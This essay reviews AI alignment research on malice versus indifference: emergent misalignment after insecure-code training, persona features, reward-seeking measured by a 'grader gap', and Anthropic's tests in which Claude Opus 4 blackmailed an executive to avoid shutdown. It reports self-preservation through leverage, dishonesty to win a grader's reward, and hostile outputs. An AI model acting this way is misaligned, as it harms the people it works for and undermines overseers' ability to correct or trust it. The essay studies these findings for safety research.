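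Whether misuse is the greater worry depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose people using AI as a weapon killed 100,000 others every year for a century, or 10 million in all. An accident that killed all eight billion people would cause more deaths on average if its probability were above 1 in 800. Hubinger's figure is far above that, though it isn't limited to accidents, and Franzen's is presumably below it. They could therefore agree about misuse and still rank the two dangers differently. The comparison also leaves out the chance that misuse itself kills everyone, for example if someone used AI to design a plague.

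In Hawking's defence, he was answering a question about evil machines, so the malice he dismissed was the machine's. On that reading, he wasn't discussing deliberate misuse by people, so he didn't rank it below accident. His closing request that students think about AI's "beneficial use" is also compatible with concern about misuse. But someone who hears only that the real risk isn't malice could easily conclude that terrorists and dictators are a minor concern.

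The machine's own attitude still matters when the malice is human. Suppose the man who hates rabbits hires a contractor to dig up the warren. A contractor who likes rabbits may refuse, but an indifferent one will do it. An AI that gives people no weight beyond its instructions is therefore a very good tool for a murderer. Making AIs obey their owners would help with the danger Hawking described but could make the danger from malicious owners worse.

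### Random and consistent mistakes

The teacher had feared software that behaves unpredictably, and Hawking replied by warning about competent software. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, January 2026) gives the teacher's fear some support. It examines whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. The researchers ran each model on the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into a consistent part and a random part.

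Suppose three bathroom scales each weigh the same 70 kg man four times. For each scale, the consistent part of the error is the square of the difference between its average reading and 70. The random part is the average squared distance of its readings from their own average. The two parts add up to the total error, and incoherence, in the study, is the random part's share of that total.

| Readings (kg) | Consistent part | Random part | Incoherence |
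|---|---|---|---|
| 73, 73, 73, 73 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 67, 73, 67, 73 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 70, 72, 70, 72 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The scales in the bottom row are much more accurate than those in the top row but also more incoherent. A model can likewise improve while a growing share of its remaining mistakes is random.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and multiple-choice questions about safety. The models' errors were more incoherent on tasks where they wrote out more reasoning or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter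 ones but noticeably more incoherent.

The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on every group of questions. Their errors on easy questions were more consistent, but their errors on the hardest ones were equally random or more random, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models learned the location of that point faster than they learned to move towards it steadily.

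The researchers conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2006 story has to get a long series of steps right, and a model that did something different on every attempt would probably fail at one of them.

But the experiments provide little evidence about Hawking's danger, because the models had the right goals. A multiple-choice question has a correct answer, a software repair has tests to pass, and the researchers believe that these measured what they wanted. They divide the consistent part of the error into the model's failure to do what its training rewarded and the designers' failure to reward the right thing. Their tasks left almost no room for the designers' failure, which causes the problem with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website. The researchers worry that where designers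 do reward the wrong thing, the resulting error would come to dominate as models improve.

Random errors are also easier to remove than consistent ones. In one test, Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question, and the random part of the error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers. If the random part starts at nine times the consistent part, incoherence is 90 per cent, and averaging 36 answers lowers it to 20 per cent. Most of the remaining error is what the model consistently gets wrong. Hägele and colleagues point out that an AI acting in the world often can't average its actions this way. It can't send 36 e-mails to a laboratory and average the results, for example, though it could write 36 drafts before sending one.

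The study's wording caused much of the dispute that followed. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong member RobertM objected that the study's technical use of "incoherence" differs from the word's ordinary meaning. A member of the research team agreed in the comments that "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the study's measure of incoherence combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. For example, longer reasoning may be a symptom of a model's confusion rather than the cause.

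So the study is fair evidence that many failures of 2025's models didn't come from the models skillfully pursuing any goal, but it is weak evidence about a highly skilled machine with a bad goal.

### Insecure code and talk of enslavement

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on about 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had security holes. Afterwards it sometimes answered questions unrelated to code with statements that AIs should enslave humans. Its answers also expressed willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world. The additional training data contained no such statements. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

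*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two comparisons the team made. Models trained on secure code didn't behave like this, and neither did models trained on insecure code that somebody had asked for as teaching material. So the security holes alone weren't enough to cause it. It seems to have mattered that the answers gave people something harmful they hadn't asked for.

The rates depend heavily on who measures them and how. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the best-known rate, 20 per cent, came from eight questions that Betley's team picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested, both very large, showed it every time.

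In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers under several sets of marking rules. They also trained a small model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and music, and it too gave some misaligned answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly bad medical, legal and security advice.

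| What the researchers measured | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o after insecure code, eight selected questions | 20% |
| GPT-4o after insecure code, 48 questions chosen in advance | 6% |
| Four open models after bad advice (Vetter and colleagues) | 17–35% |
| A small model after unpopular tastes (Gupta and colleagues) | 6% |
| One set of answers under different marking rules (Gupta and colleagues) | 4–13% |

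Changing the marking rules could triple the rate even if the answers stayed the same, so small differences between studies mean little. But the effect is real enough to need an explanation, and researchers have offered several.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched GPT-4o's internal activity for patterns that grew stronger after training on bad answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They called the most influential pattern a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. A reasoning model trained to give bad answers sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy". A version of GPT-4o trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on about 200 examples of good behaviour reversed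 the effect of training on insecure code.

To find out where such personas come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the same kind of pattern. They found fictional villains, stories of domination, and sarcastic or angry opinion pieces. In one model, strengthening a single pattern raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62 per cent, compared with 35 per cent after training on bad advice. However, training models on the web pages themselves mostly made them incoherent. The models became clearly misaligned only when another AI had turned the pages into questions and answers, and then in at most about 11 per cent of answers. The researchers suggest that the villainous persona was already in the model, and that the new training attached it to the role of assistant.

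Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. They used the model's internal activity before training to measure how closely each test question resembled the harmful training examples. After training, questions that resembled the examples more closely tended to get more evil answers. Models simply instructed to be evil didn't show this pattern consistently. Rewriting the harmful examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the effect by about half.

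Schreiber and Goldstein blame the misalignment on training for too long. In their experiments, the models learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. Stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment, after the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task.

These explanations are more compatible than their titles suggest. A model could learn a villainous character from human writing and express it mainly in situations that resemble its later training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) is consistent with this. Models trained on insecure code mixed with harmless conversation seemed fine in ordinary tests, but gave misaligned answers when their instructions suggested that they were helping with code.

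### What hatred would require

In the example of the builder and the rabbits, the malicious builder is the one who would give up other goals to see rabbits suffer. None of these experiments tests whether a model would do the same. The models answered questions and somebody scored the text, so a hostile answer didn't require them to give up a goal. To show malice, a model would have to sacrifice some other goal to hurt people, and do so in many different situations.

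Hostile text can have simpler explanations than malice. Gupta and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can come from playing a role, following unclear instructions, applying a habit that training rewarded, or pursuing a real goal. Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to complete sentences, including one that began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code wrote that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun". The second completion doesn't establish that the model wants to hurt anyone, since a crime novelist could write the same words as fiction.

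The hostility is also unstable. Li and colleagues added a few random words or fragments to the end of a question without changing its meaning. On a scale of evil from 0 to 100, the average scores for a single question then varied by 50 to 75 points, depending on what they had added. In a person, hostility that came and went with a few irrelevant words would not seem like hatred.

This is only partly reassuring. A model that plays a villain while it controls a company's bank account can empty the account just as a real villain would. The model would be imitating people who wanted to do harm, and the human writing it learned from includes a great deal of hostility. In the atoms sentence, by contrast, the harm is a means to a further goal, and in the anthill example it is a side effect.

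Human writing also includes a great deal of kindness. A model trained on it therefore doesn't start out like the AI in "The AI does not hate you", which has no attitude of any kind. The model can write both hateful and loving text, but it is hard to find out whether hatred or love has much influence on what it does.

### Pleasing the grader

Some of the best evidence for the two sentences comes from reward-seekers, which are models that have learned to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Developers give a model tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The developers hope that the model will learn to do the tasks well, but it might become a reward-seeker instead.

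In one example, researchers asked a model for a random odd number, but the request included stray data suggesting that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

As long as the grader wants what everyone else wants, a reward-seeker looks exactly like a model that means well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing a loop in code, while OpenAI's leaders prefer the longer way. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

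grader gap = (use of the compact style when the grader wants it) − (use of it when the leaders want it).

If the copies use the compact style in 80 and 30 per cent of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap is negative for a model that follows the leaders and zero for one that follows neither.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during training. When they set other authorities against one another, such as users against OpenAI's leaders, the gaps stayed near zero. As a check, they tested a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for high scores. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

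The tests of honesty matter more here than the tests of loop style, because the wrong style of loop doesn't hurt anyone. In one honesty test, a model promises its supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. The late version of o3 was much more likely than the early one to be honest or dishonest depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

This fits Hawking's picture quite well. The model has no ill will toward anyone. It has become better at getting something that isn't quite what its makers wanted. If a reward-seeker doesn't value people for their own sake, it will treat them well only as long as someone rewards it for doing so.

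But the grader gap shows only which side wins when the two conflict, not that the weight is zero. A model that cared a good deal about its users and slightly more about its score would also side with the grader. The evidence about o3 comes from one training run, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as a reward-seeker whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal.

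Even a perfect reward-seeker might not want very much. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic kind as wanting a high reward for its present task, though it warns that other, similar motives are at least as plausible. An AI that cares only about that reward is like the coffee robot, which wants only to deliver the coffee. Such an AI might cheat or lie to get its reward, but it would have little use for the resources of the solar system.

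### Advice and stories

In one of Anthropic's tests, a fictional company plans to shut down an AI. The AI can read the company's e-mails, which show that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96 per cent of the time.

The reasoning such models wrote down could illustrate an instrumental goal. In one case the AI's assigned goal was to serve American interests. It reasoned that it couldn't do this after a shutdown, and that the affair gave it the most effective way to prevent one. It expressed no dislike of Kyle. If he had cancelled the shutdown for some other reason, the AI would have had nothing to gain by hurting him.

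Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do, rather than working out what to do from first principles. The situation was unfamiliar because nearly all its safety training had consisted of conversations, with very little about acting on its own. In a similar test, the model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the character named Claude.

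They then tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
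| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone did surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests, but adding explanations of the reasons helped much more. In the advice training, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only helped him think it through, so the AI wasn't tempted itself. This training worked as well as training on nearly thirty times as much material resembling the tests, and it did better on a broader check for bad behaviour.

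The team also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent by training models on invented documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well, though the stories weren't about blackmail. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but a low score doesn't guarantee good behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on scenarios like those in the test, yet it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

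These results count against one version of the claim that AIs will be indifferent by default, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that a superintelligence won't care about people even slightly. A model trained on human writing has at least been exposed to the idea that people matter, and a fairly small amount of further training gave this idea more influence in situations that the training hadn't covered. That gives some support to Greenblatt's high estimate of the chance that AIs would care at least a little, though the results don't establish whether his figure is right.

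The evidence concerns behaviour, and a model can behave as though people matter without giving them weight. Kutasov and colleagues found a small sign of this difference. Their models answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believed, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A reward-seeking model could also pass every test it recognised as a test. However, most of the team's experiments trained models on examples and stories instead of scoring their answers, so the additional training gave the models little opportunity to learn what a grader wanted.

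Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the improvement would survive further training with rewards, and it did. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so there was no reason for it to undo the improvement. Højmark and colleagues studied a run that rewarded ability and found models increasingly siding with the grader. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. One test would be to start with a model trained on their advice and stories, put it through a long run like o3's, and measure the grader gap at each stage.
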